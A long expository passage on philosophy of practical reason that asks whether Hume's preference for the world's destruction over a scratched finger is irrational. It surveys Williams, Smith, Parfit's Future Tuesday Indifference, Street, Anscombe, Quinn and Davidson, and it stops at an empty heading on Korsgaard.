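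Peter Railton, another American philosopher, has a version that handles the sausage case better. According to Loeb, Railton identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation. The informed man might find sausages disgusting and still want his ordinary self to go on enjoying them. Railton's version doesn't help much with the scratched finger, though, because if the woman's informed self still minded the scratch more than anything else, she would presumably want her ordinary self to avoid it too.

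Brandt's reliance on the science of the day also makes his test more lenient than Hume's in one respect. If every scientist alive had been fooled into agreeing with the man who believes that a scratch would release a plague, the man's preference for the end of the world would survive cognitive psychotherapy, but Hume would still call it unreasonable in the loose sense.

### Williams on reasons a person can reach

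The philosopher Bernard Williams asked a slightly different question, about what a person has reason to do. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), he argued that people have a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to motives they already have. He later wrote that there must be a "sound deliberative route" from those motives to the action.

The motives include desires in the everyday sense, but Williams also counts loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad. He stresses that motives need not be selfish. Like Hume, he faults motives that depend on false beliefs, and he holds that they give no reasons. A man who mistakes petrol for gin, for example, has no reason to drink it.

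In Williams's account, deliberation also does more than find means. People can work out how to fit two plans into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or work out what would count as an entertaining evening, given that they want one. They can imagine an outcome more concretely and find that they no longer want it, or that they now want something new.

Suppose the woman who dreads the scratch loves her brother and wants to finish the history of her village that she is writing. These motives give her reasons to save the world, since its end would kill her brother and leave the history unfinished. She may not have connected them with her choice, and she may well change her mind once she does. But if she has no motives like these to reason from, and imagining the world's end doesn't move her, then on Williams's view she has no reason to accept the scratch.

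Williams's example of someone with nothing to start from is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no reflection on his motives would lead him to enlist. His family may still say that there is a reason for him to enlist, but Williams thinks such statements are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. If they mean to suggest that Owen is irrational, Williams calls that "bluff".

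Williams could agree that the survival of the world matters far more than family pride. But critics who say that pride is a poor reason for anything, and the survival of the world an excellent one, would still have to explain how the woman could reason her way from what she cares about to caring about the world. Williams says that critics can call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, but he thinks "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality", and the same would go for the woman.

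Williams does not say how far deliberation can go. He thinks there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he regards this vagueness as a merit of his account. So he cannot rule out that the woman would come to care about the world by reflecting on her motives. He also warns that we seldom know that someone lacks a motive. If a man refuses medicine he needs and says he has no interest in his health, people often suspect that at some level he must want to be well. Anyone who met the woman would be right to suspect something similar. But Williams denies that rationality can be independent of a person's existing motives, so his account does not require her preference to disappear.

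Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, concludes from her discussion of Brandt, Williams and others that on this kind of view, final ends can be rationally judged only by how well they serve further ends. This is slightly unfair to Brandt, who does offer a standard. But she is right that neither philosopher condemns an end for its content. Both would allow a woman to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of her finger if her dread of scratches were persistent enough and she had little else to care about.

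### Smith on convergence

Michael Smith accepts most of Williams's account of deliberation, but in *The Moral Problem* he rejects the Humean view that people's reasons depend on which desires they happen to have. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's main additions to Williams's account are that the person must be free of conditions that distort deliberation, such as depression, and must care whether her desires are coherent and justified.

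Those additions are not enough to rule out strange ends. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains that people can have very different ultimate desires without any apparent failure of generality, coherence or unity. If the woman made her preference more general by minding everyone's scratches, not only her own, more than the end of the world, she would be even odder but no less coherent.

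In the book, Smith therefore added that a desire is beyond reasoned criticism only if everyone whose desires were otherwise beyond criticism would share it. "Everyone" here includes every possible person, whatever they first wanted. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, and people in some other possible world might agree on something else.

Smith's version would count against the woman's preference if fully rational people would all come to prefer the scratch. If they did all converge, she would almost certainly be the one who had to change. They could in principle all come to share her preference instead, but it is hard to believe that thinking more carefully about the end of the world would make most people mind it less.

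She might protest that her dread of scratches is just a matter of taste, and Smith allows for tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who preferred wine would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel replies with a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, whereas he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Most people would presumably think of the finger as Gibbard thinks of cruelty, and would want themselves to save the world even if they came to mind scratches as much as the woman does. Sobel argues that Smith's convergence would require all rational people to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and on what to want where taste does not decide.

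Smith's main evidence that they would agree was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has settled disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel doubts that this supports so large a claim. He says that much past agreement came from faulty reasoning or religious authority, among people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, and that some of it arose because those who disagreed were in no position to object. Even an impressive record of agreement among human beings would be weak evidence that all possible rational agents would agree, however different their starting points.

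The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect fully coherent desires to converge as we do fully coherent a priori beliefs, which people can justify by thought alone. The comparison gives us good reason not to dismiss convergence just because people disagree now. But Smith himself notes that truth keeps beliefs from being arbitrary, and that ultimate desires are neither true nor false. Something other than truth would therefore have to make those desires converge.

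In his 2024 paper Smith concedes that he never found it. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each studied the other's arguments and revised their views until those views fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, while Shcanlon wants people to live by principles they can justify to one another. To show that fully rational people would agree, Smith must say which of the two has gone wrong. He cannot pick the one who is mistaken about what is desirable, because he was relying on convergence to establish what is desirable. He now calls his original attempt to show that anything is desirable in this sense "a failure", and looks for a better argument in the nature of agency.

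Sobel points out that on Smith's original view, if rational people would not converge in their desires, nobody has any reasons at all, even to avoid pain. He finds this hard to take seriously. The woman would then be in the same position as everyone else. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that moral commitments do not depend on expecting all rational agents to accept them. If so, we can be horrified by the woman's preference without predicting that she would lose it on reflection.

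### The ideally coherent Caligula

Because Smith requires all fully rational people to agree, a single exception would refute him. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes this objection with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no requirement to avoid harming people outside his organisation. Gibbard's example is more extreme and has become the standard one. His "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, aims at the suffering of others and makes no error of fact or logic.

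This Caligula has thought a great deal about what his victims feel, and the more clearly he pictures their pain, the more he wants to cause it. Vivid imagination might well cure someone who had never thought about his victims' feelings, but Brandt's therapy would not weaken this Caligula's aim, and deliberation of Williams's kind would mostly help him pursue it. Sharon Street, who defends a Humean view of reasons, accepts that such a person is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture people.

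A defender of convergence can reply that Gibbard has described this Caligula but has not shown that he is possible. Someone could also describe a mathematician who reasons without error and discovers the largest prime number, and this would sound possible to anyone who didn't know Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Likewise, saying that Caligula makes no mistake does not prove that he could reflect perfectly and still want people to suffer, because that is what is in dispute.

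This is a good reply to anyone who treats the example as a proof. But we know the mathematician is impossible because Euclid's proof shows what is wrong with the description, and nobody has produced a comparable proof about Caligula. His aim does not obviously fail any requirement on Smith's list apart from convergence itself. Wanting as much suffering as possible is about as general and unified as wanting as much happiness as possible. Whether anyone could recognise such a creature as an agent is a further question, but the burden of proof seems to be on those who say that reflection would change him.

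The woman needs less defending than Caligula, because she wishes nobody harm and just minds the scratch more than the world's destruction. Most real people who said they shared her preference would probably give it up after an hour of seriously imagining their own families dying. If she has done this and her preference has not changed, it is defective under this test only if rational people would converge on a different preference, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

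## Parfit's case that some ultimate preferences are irrational

Derek Parfit thought the most important question about a person's preferences was whether what she wants is worth wanting. We can correct her beliefs, check her preferences for consistency and ask her to reflect without asking that question. Parfit argued that if a preference is irrational because of its object, it is irrational even in someone who has made no mistake and would never give it up.

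### Parfit on the scratched finger

Parfit discusses Hume's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compares several theories on which people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires. The simplest takes those desires as they stand, and Parfit quotes Hume's three examples to show how little room it leaves for criticising them. Another, the Deliberative Theory, counts only the desires people would have after informed and clear-headed deliberation. Parfit supposes that after such deliberation he still prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger, and that he owns a "Doomsday Machine". On the Deliberative Theory, it would be rational for him to switch the machine on, and he suggests that readers may want to reject the theory for that reason.

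A defender of the theory could say that nobody who deliberated ideally would have this preference. If this means that anyone who has it doesn't count as thinking clearly, Parfit answers that the defender has conceded the point by already deciding which preferences are irrational. If the defender is instead predicting what clear-headed people would want, Parfit thinks the prediction is hard to check and wouldn't fully meet the objection even if it were correct. If some desires are irrational in themselves, a complete theory of rationality should include that fact, whether or not anyone sensible ever has them.

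Parfit therefore proposes a version he calls critical, on which people have most reason to fulfil whichever of their present desires are not irrational. It allows that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", and a desire can be more or less open to it.

### Reasons that come from the thing wanted

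Parfit rejects Hume's narrow account of reason and argues that people have reasons for wanting and doing things as well as for believing them. If someone asks a woman why she is reading a certain book, she will probably say that it is witty, or that it explains how the First World War began, rather than that she wants to read it. Her reason is whatever makes the book worth reading. Parfit concludes that a desire is irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational if the object is worth avoiding.

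In his later paper Parfit calls these reasons "object-given" and distinguishes them from the benefits of having a desire. Suppose he knows that someone will torture him tomorrow. He would have a happier evening if he could make himself want the torture for its own sake, so it might be rational to do so. The desire would still be irrational, because nothing about torture is worth wanting. Similarly, a prize from a rich eccentric could give someone a reason to acquire Hume's preference, but it would not make the end of the world any less bad.

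Objectivism about reasons holds that some facts give people reasons whatever they want. Its rival, subjectivism, holds that all of a person's reasons depend on what that person wants, or would want after informed deliberation. Parfit argues that subjectivists cannot explain how anyone could have a reason for an ultimate desire. A man's desire to be healthy can give him a reason to want exercise. But if he hates pain for its own sake, then on their view his reason for hating it would have to come from the fact that he hates it, and having a desire is not a reason to have it. All his reasons would then depend on desires he has no reason to have, which is why Parfit says that subjectivist theories are "built on sand".

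Parfit also argues that Hume used the wrong word. In the *Enquiry* passage about the man who exercises for his health, Hume concludes that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit says Hume should have written "desired", because to call a thing desirable is to say that it has features that give people reasons to want it, and Hume denied that there were such reasons.

Hume could accept the correction without giving up much, since his regress argument needs only the premise that people desire some things for their own sake. It is also not obvious that subjectivism lacks a foundation. Parfit assumes that a desire can give a person reasons to take the means only if there was already a reason for the desire, much as Korsgaard assumed about ends, and subjectivists deny this. His own chains of reasons also end, with claims such as that the nature of agony gives people a reason to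 avoid it. He offers no further support for these claims, since he thinks that nobody can explain the concept of a reason in other terms. They may still be more believable than the claims where subjectivists stop, but he has to use examples to persuade people of that.

Parfit does not think a desire is irrational just because it is strange. He defends the philosopher Thomas Nagel's whim to have parsley on the moon, and even the desire of lovers who jump off a cliff at the height of their ecstasy so that it will never fade. He also does not think people can be irrational in liking or disliking a sensation they are having, such as a cold shower or the squeak of chalk. So if a scratch felt like torture to the woman who prefers the end of the world, Parfit would not call her dislike of that feeling irrational. But her preference is about a future scratch that she knows will only sting for a minute,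 and he thinks attitudes to future pains can be irrational.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

To show that ultimate preferences can be irrational, Parfit imagines a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He never cares about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays, though when a Tuesday arrives he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday.

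He has no false beliefs that could explain this. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He doesn't think Tuesdays are holy or unlucky, and he knows that they are only a convention of the calendar. His preferences on a given day can also be consistent with one another. Parfit supposes that he is thinking clearly, so reflection would not change his preferences. The man passes every test that Hume's followers usually accept, but Parfit still finds him irrational. He prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit says "is no reason."

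The man's concern is arbitrary in a particular way. Agony feels the same on any day of the week, so his preference depends on nothing about the agony except its position in the calendar. Parfit gives two more examples of concern that stops at an arbitrary line:

- A man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now.
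- Another man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his house, but does nothing for those who live a mile and a quarter away.

Parfit expects the objection that his invented people are too bizarre to discuss usefully. He answers that their attitudes are crude versions of common ones. Many people put off a visit to the dentist although they know that waiting will make the drilling worse. They care less about a pain because it is further away, which is also a fact about its position in time. Parfit thinks it is "more weakly" irrational to choose an hour of agony tomorrow over an hour of mild pain now, since distance in time might be some reason to care less. But he thinks a single day could hardly make up for so large a difference in pain.

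A Humean can explain some of this without giving up Hume's principle. Most people dread pain because of how it feels. Anyone who minds pain only for that reason is inconsistent by his own values if he minds it less on Tuesdays. But the man in Parfit's example wants to avoid pain on days other than Tuesday, so he doesn't mind future pain only for how it feels. A Humean has to say that this preference is very odd but that nothing is wrong with the man's reasoning.

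The Tuesday man is a better example for Parfit's purpose than Hume's finger. His choice about the operation hurts only himself, so moral horror does not affect our judgment of whether he is irrational. The comparison is also more controlled, because the man cares about his own pain on the other six days of the week, as everyone does, and only the date makes a difference. A scratch and the end of the world differ in almost every way. Most importantly, the Tuesday example does not require Parfit to show that rationality requires concern for others. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls that question controversial and leaves it open, writing that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational".

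This last remark makes it doubtful whether the principles Parfit states in that book condemn Hume's preference. He invites readers to find the preference irrational, but the arguments he then gives concern arbitrary attitudes to pain.

### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011) Parfit turns the same thought into an argument against every form of subjectivism. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines a draft of it and notes that it is the only one of Parfit's three arguments against subjectivism that he calls "decisive". Spelled out a little, it goes:

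1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in the future, whatever they now want.
2. Someone could know all the relevant facts, deliberate ideally and still have no present desire that avoiding future agony would serve.
3. Subjectivism implies that this person has no reason now to avoid future agony.
4. So subjectivism is false.

An older objection is that subjectivists cannot explain why people have reasons to be moral even if they do not care about morality. Many subjectivists, as Sobel points out, accept that some people have no reason to be moral, but very few would accept that some have no reason to avoid agony.

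Subjectivists may object that agony always involves a desire, because anyone in agony wants it to stop. Parfit answers that this desire arises only once the agony has begun. He describes a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future, and who still wouldn't care after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, the illness will frustrate many strong desires, but she doesn't have those desires yet. Subjectivist theories count only what people want now, or would want now if they deliberated on the facts, so they imply that she has no reason to stop smoking.

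The argument has less force against Hume himself. If the sceptical reading of the *Treatise* is right, he would deny the first premise. This is consistent, but it implies that a man who is about to put his hand into a fire, because he does not care what he will feel in a second's time, has no reason not to. Hume could add that anyone watching would pity the man and try to stop him. Most people would probably think that the man himself also has a reason to stop.

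### Street and Chappell on the Tuesday man

Sharon Street holds a Humean view of reasons that allows for a coherent Caligula. She replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that the man in his example seems much less irrational once one imagines his life in detail. Richard Chappell sets out and criticises her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

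Street asks what happens to the man on Tuesday itself. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, so that he begins to mind the pain and regrets booking the operation. From Wednesday to Monday he schemes to make the suffering fall on a Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the scheme, almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. If so, the problem with his Monday plans may be that they are unfair to the person he will be the next day, and it is no longer clear that they are irrational.

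This version is closest to Parfit's own description, in which on Tuesdays the man cares about his pain in the normal way. It lets Humeans explain why he seems irrational by pointing out that he knowingly arranges something he will soon be desperate to cancel. They can say this makes his life go badly without saying he violates any requirement of reason on either day.

Street's other version of the man, whom she calls Indy, is also indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Some strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle in which he grows calm and detached every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might while walking over hot coals. He still feels the sensation, but it does not make him suffer in the usual way. It doesn't seem foolish for him to book a painful operation for the one day of the week when pain doesn't bother him.

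Chappell agrees that Indy may be reasonable, but only because Indy is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So his Tuesday pains feel different from his other pains, and he may be responding to that difference rather than to the date.

Chappell therefore describes a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesdays as such. To distinguish this man from Indy, he imagines a machine that can give a person any experience. The person must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy does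 too, he no longer looks reasonable. If Indy refuses, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and was just lucky that he didn't normally suffer on them. Chappell concludes that real Future Tuesday Indifference seems as irrational as ever.

This answers Street's defence of Indy well, but it does not prove that the remaining man is irrational. It removes a distraction and then relies on the reader's intuition, as *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* admits. Street can still say that the verdict changed with the details, which is a reason to be careful about judging people whom nobody has imagined very fully.

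Her method does little to defend the woman who minds the scratch more than the end of the world. We could understand this woman better if we imagined her as calm and detached about everything except small pains. But Indy's detachment matters because it removes most of what was bad about the pain, since, as Parfit himself holds, a sensation is bad for the person who has it only if that person dislikes it. The woman's detachment would not stop eight billion people from dying, and an objectivist who thinks that their deaths give her a reason to accept the scratch will think so however calm she is.

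The woman's case, however, lacks the conflict found in the midnight version. On Tuesday the man is in agony and protests against what he did on Monday, but if the world ends quickly and painlessly, the woman will not be there to regret her choice. So a Humean who blames the man's apparent irrationality on his conflict with his later self need not find anything wrong with her.

### Can later desires give reasons now?

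Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can accept this too. He thinks Parfit has defined subjectivism too narrowly. On Sobel's usual definition, a theory is subjectivist so far as it makes people's reasons depend on what they would favour under certain conditions, and this does not limit the relevant attitudes to present ones. A person in agony strongly disfavours what she is feeling. If that attitude can give her a reason beforehand to avoid the agony, the agony argument fails at its third step.

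Parfit tries to block this by distinguishing disliking a sensation from wanting not to have it, and claims that only the wanting is a desire. He argues that desires can be fulfilled or unfulfilled but dislikes cannot, and that people can dislike only what they are feeling now, though they can want things for next year. If he is right, the reason to avoid agony depends on a dislike, so subjectivists, who appeal to desires, cannot claim that reason.

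Sobel replies that these differences show at most that disliking a sensation isn't the same as wanting not to be having a sensation one dislikes. Disliking could still be another kind of desire. He argues that degrees of liking go together with preferences, since it is hard to see how anyone could like one whisky's taste more than another's without preferring that whisky for its taste. He adds that subjectivists have always had grounds for trusting some desires more than others. They should give most weight to desires based on an accurate idea of their object, and nobody has a more accurate idea of a sensation than the person feeling it.

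Sobel seems right that likes and dislikes are close enough to desires for a subjectivist to use. It is harder to say whether future likes and dislikes count now. Parfit says that anyone who appeals to the smoker's future desires has already given up a desire-based theory, because they claim that she ought to care about her future although she does not. That may be partly a dispute over labels, since Sobel's reasons still all come from what somebody favours at some time. But there is also a real problem, which Shemmer (2020) discusses in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*. Shemmer asks whether the reasons a person will have later give her reasons now, with future agony as the central example. If they do, it can't be because she now wants to satisfy her later desires, since the smoker has no such desire. The rule that later desires count would then apply to her whatever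 she now wants, just as the rule about taking the means to one's ends is supposed to.

A subjectivist who accepts this rule also has to give up some of what Hume said. A man who buys a sports car instead of paying into a pension will want the money when he is seventy. If that future desire gives him a reason now, he may be acting against his strongest reasons. The first of Hume's examples to become open to criticism is therefore the third, preferring one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good", and not the one about the finger.

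The wider subjectivism may also count against the woman's preference. She would presumably enjoy many things over the coming years, and if future dislikes can give her a reason to avoid agony, future likes should be able to give her a reason to stay alive. But her case is not quite the same as the smoker's, because the smoker will have later desires that go unsatisfied if she falls ill, whereas the woman will have no later desires if the world ends. Subjectivists would have to decide whether likes she will have only if she survives can give her a reason to survive.

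Changing the example removes this complication. Suppose that she has an hour left to live, and that if she refuses the scratch, the world will end painlessly just after her death. The scratch would sting and would not improve anything else she will ever feel. If she cares about nobody else, a subjectivist who counts all of her present and future desires must say that she has more reason to refuse. Sobel's reply therefore explains why everyone should avoid agony, but it gives no grounds for criticising this version of Hume's preference.

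### From agony to the end of the world

The dying woman is also a hard case for objectivists, because they disagree about whose welfare gives a person reasons. Parfit lists a theory on which people have most reason to want whatever is best for everyone, considered impartially. On that theory, she clearly has most reason to prefer the sting. But he says that most objectivist theories don't require people to be impartial, and allow them to give special weight to themselves and to those they love. If she loves nobody, she would have no reason to accept the sting on a theory that counted only her own welfare and that of her loved ones.

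In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit quotes the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who asked how it could be reasonable to take the point of view of a part once one knows that the whole exists. The question fits Hume's example well, since the choice is between a finger and the world. Parfit replies on the egoist's behalf that she is asking what it is rational for her to do, and she is not the whole. This reply assumes that something can be a reason for one person and not for another. The sting of a scratched finger gives her a reason to avoid it, and perhaps other people's deaths give reasons only to them.

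An objectivist can give that defence, but it is hard to sustain. Someone who thinks that agony gives people reasons because of what it is like must accept that other people's agony is like that too. Caring more about one's own sting than about a stranger's headache is ordinary partiality, but treating the deaths of eight billion strangers as no reason at all is much harder to defend. An objectivist who gives each death even a tiny weight will have to condemn the woman. So objectivism probably implies that her preference is irrational, if it includes the claim that other people's lives give everyone some reason to protect them. The agony argument does not establish that claim, since it concerns only a person's own future.

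The argument that some ultimate preferences are irrational usually rests on intuition, and some intuitions of absurdity are better evidence than others. Parfit himself warns against some of them. He says that people have been told for more than two thousand years that it is irrational to act against one's own interests, so it is no surprise that many find this obvious. A Humean can make a similar point about pain. Natural selection would have favoured ancestors who dreaded future injuries, and their descendants would find it crazy not to dread them, whether or not reason requires it.

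Moderate Humeans, at least, cannot treat this as a reason to ignore intuitions altogether, because they rely on intuition themselves when they say that cyclic preferences are irrational or that people must take the means to their ends. The intuition about agony is also unusually firm. Even Sobel, who defends subjectivism, would rather widen his theory than deny it. The intuition persists even when the man who ignores future Tuesdays harms nobody else and bears pain in the usual way. A theory of reasons that cannot explain it has a serious problem.

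The intuition about the finger helps Parfit much less. Even in the dying woman's case, it may be only moral horror. Someone who already believes that other people's deaths give the dying woman a reason to accept the scratch can explain why she is irrational, but the example gives anyone else little ground for believing that she is.

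## Whether being an agent rules the preference out

Parfit's objection to the preference about the finger depends on the premise that other people's deaths give everyone a reason to prevent them. Some philosophers have tried to start instead from the premise that the woman who minds the scratch more wants things and acts on what she wants, which she could hardly deny. One argument is that people cannot want just anything, so a preference as strange as hers may not be a real preference. Another, called constitutivism, is that some requirements bind everyone who acts, because meeting them is part of being an agent, and that destroying the world to avoid a scratch would violate one of them.

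### Anscombe's saucer of mud

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) suggests an experiment for readers who think that a person can want anything at all. The reader tells somebody "I want a saucer of mud" and adds that the mud is not for anything. A listener who took this seriously would try to find out what seemed good about the mud. It might be a symbol, or delightful in some way, or the speaker might just like to have something of his own. If the speaker rejects all these suggestions and says that he merely wants it, Anscombe thinks he has deprived the word "want" of its sense.

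Anscombe calls a satisfactory answer a "desirability characterization", a description that shows what the person finds good about the thing. Once the listener has one, he no longer needs to ask "what for?" Hume's man who exercises for his health can stop at hating pain, because "it hurts" shows what is bad about being ill. Nobody can stop at wanting mud in the same way. So Anscombe accepts that chains of wants end, but she restricts where they can end.

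*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes the claim that wanting requires "that a man should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong about the thing, as when he wants a useless tonic because he thinks it will make him healthy. But the good he has in mind, here health, must really be one of the many forms of good.

This condition does not exclude wicked wants. Anscombe says that Satan's line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", makes sense as long as he can explain what is good about evil. He might say that goodness is slavish and that choosing evil keeps his will free. Many philosophers think even this condition is too strict because, as Frey (2023) notes, they hold that people commonly do things intentionally without seeing anything good in them. Velleman complained in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that Anscombe's Satan is rather sappy, since he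 loves the good after all.

Even if Anscombe's condition is right, the woman who dreads the scratch easily meets it. If someone asks why she wants to avoid the scratch, she can say that it would sting. She does not have to find anything good about the end of the world, because she does not want it for its own sake and only minds it less than the scratch.

A critic could make the condition stricter by requiring a description under which the scratch seems *worse* than the end of the world. The person with Hume's preference may be able to supply that too. If the world will end painlessly, she can say that the scratch would hurt her and the end of the world would not. Most people would think this a dreadful reason for her choice, but they would understand it.

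Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that even the request for mud is less puzzling than it looks. A man who says he wants a fish means that he wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is on a river bank with a rod. Listeners fill in the missing words without noticing, because they know what people usually do with fish. They can't do this with a saucer of mud, but if someone says he wants one brought to him and placed in his hands, they know exactly what he wants and can conclude that he is weird.

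Lenman therefore distinguishes not knowing *what* a person wants from not seeing *why* anyone would want it, and thinks Anscombe confuses the two. Hume's sentence makes clear which outcome the person prefers. At most, it is unintelligible why anyone would prefer it, and even this is only partly obscure, since everybody knows why people avoid scratches.

Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, has more sympathy for Anscombe's condition, but he too allows that people can want things without being able to say what is good about them. He imagines a visitor who joins in the rituals of a foreign community until he finds himself wanting to gnaw the bones of the dead. The visitor sees this as somehow desirable but can't yet explain how. Platts thinks many of us are in this position with our own desires, and gives the example of a lonely husband who kisses a photograph of his wife before going to sleep.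 The woman can say more in defence of her aversion than the visitor can about the bones, but she may be unable to explain why her aversion is so strong.

### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn invented another strange desire in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993). A man is in a state that makes him turn on any switched-off radio he sees. He isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn accepts that this state may help explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but says it "does not make the act sensible". He thinks it gives the man no reason to turn on radios, even when doing so has no downside.

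Quinn argued against the form of subjectivism about reasons that treats a desire as only a tendency to bring something about. He thought that desires can help to justify a person's choices, but only when the person also sees something good in what they want.

Quinn offered no argument for his verdict on the radio man, so Smithies and Weiss supply one in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They imagine him reflecting on what he is doing. He notices that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios, that it does nobody any good, and that the mere fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. He can only reasonably conclude that he has no reason to do it. Smithies and Weiss hold that a person has a reason, in the sense that bears on what it is rational for her to do, only if reflection would make it reasonable for her to believe she has one. They conclude that the radio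 man has no reason to turn on radios.

They disagree with Quinn about what Radio Man lacks, which they think is feeling. He is not attracted to turning on radios, and they conclude that he does not even desire to turn them on, because they think desires give people reasons only by disposing them to feel attracted or averse to things.

The woman who dreads the scratch feels averse to it. Smithies and Weiss can therefore say that she has some reason to avoid it, and Quinn could presumably agree, since avoiding pain is good. But everyone has that much reason to avoid a scratch. We need to know more about what she feels to see whether the radio man example bears on the *weight* she gives to avoiding it.

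Suppose she minds a scratch no more than other people do, and the thought of everyone dying upsets her as much as it would them, but she has a tendency to choose the end of the world whenever this would spare her finger. Her condition is very like the radio man's. If Quinn is right, the tendency adds nothing to the slight reason that the sting gives her, and she would probably be as bewildered by her choice as everyone else. Hume might still count this tendency as a preference, because he says that people know some calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. If so, on Quinn's view, one version of Hume's preference gives the person who has it no reason to act on it.

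Now suppose that she dreads the scratch overwhelmingly, while the end of the world leaves her fairly calm. Some people have fears a little like this. They are so frightened of needles that they refuse injections they badly need, although they know the pain will last a second. Their friends may be exasperated, but they easily understand that these people are afraid of needles. So an aversion to something people ordinarily avoid is still intelligible when someone gives it a very strange weight.

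This does not show that the aversion is rational. People who are afraid of needles often understand their fear and still call it irrational.

Lenman also replies to Quinn on behalf of subjectivists, arguing that it is a mistake to examine one desire in isolation. A man might turn on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music, while also knowing that he might come to regret a life without pleasure and that people tend to avoid those who never have fun. As we add such details, it becomes harder to say what his desires have left out. On Lenman's view, people get their reasons from large, stable patterns of desire, and a creature that only wanted to eat plankton would probably never form the idea of a reason.

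If Lenman is right, it matters a great deal how the woman's dread fits with the rest of her life. A sudden horror of scratches would be out of place in the life of someone devoted to her brother and her garden, but less so in the life of a woman who had always arranged everything around avoiding small pains and had never been attached to anybody.

### Finding a person largely reasonable

The American philosophers Donald Davidson (1917–2003) and David Lewis (1941–2001) considered how we can work out what another person believes and wants. Any action can be explained by more than one combination of beliefs and desires. If a man goes out in the rain without an umbrella, he may want to stay dry and think it is sunny, or he may know it is raining and want to get wet.

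In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued that anyone interpreting a person must look for an account on which that person is consistent, believes mostly true things and loves what is good, all by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought that if we could not find a creature largely reasonable, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs and desires. Platts reports that Davidson also found "an air of self-evidence" in the doctrine that people who act intentionally do so in the light of some imagined good.

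Lewis used Anscombe's example in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that interpreters should, where they can, avoid ascribing a basic desire for a saucer of mud. They should also assume that a person wants a long life, rather than that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. Her behaviour might fit both accounts equally well, so something besides her behaviour has to count against the bizarre one.

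People who interpret others charitably have good grounds to doubt anyone who claims to have Hume's preference. Suppose a woman says she would rather see the world end than have her finger scratched, but she keeps a bad-tempered cat and prunes her roses without gloves. It would be much more sensible to conclude that she is joking or trying to sound interesting than to believe her.

Suppose a woman refuses to own a cat and wears thick gloves all day to avoid being scratched, and once signed over her house to a man who threatened her with a pin. Someone offers her a button that would save her finger by ending the world. If she understands what it does and reaches for it, the best explanation might be that she minds the scratch more than the end of the world. Her other attitudes help to make this credible, because she believes what the evidence supports, dislikes pain and acts to get what she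 wants. Charitable interpretation requires only that enough of her attitudes be reasonable for the rest to make sense.

Lewis himself distinguishes desires that are wicked or one-sided from those that make no sense at all. Her desire seems extremely one-sided, since she cares about something everyone cares about and hardly about anything else.

Even if charity ruled out her preference, that would show only that nobody could have it, but Hume's critics want to show that someone who had it would be making a mistake. Davidson's standard is also partly a moral one, since the interpreter looks for a person who loves the good. A critic who infers from it that the woman is irrational still has to answer the original question of why failing to love what most people love is a failure of reason.

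### Korsgaard's argument from acting on reasons

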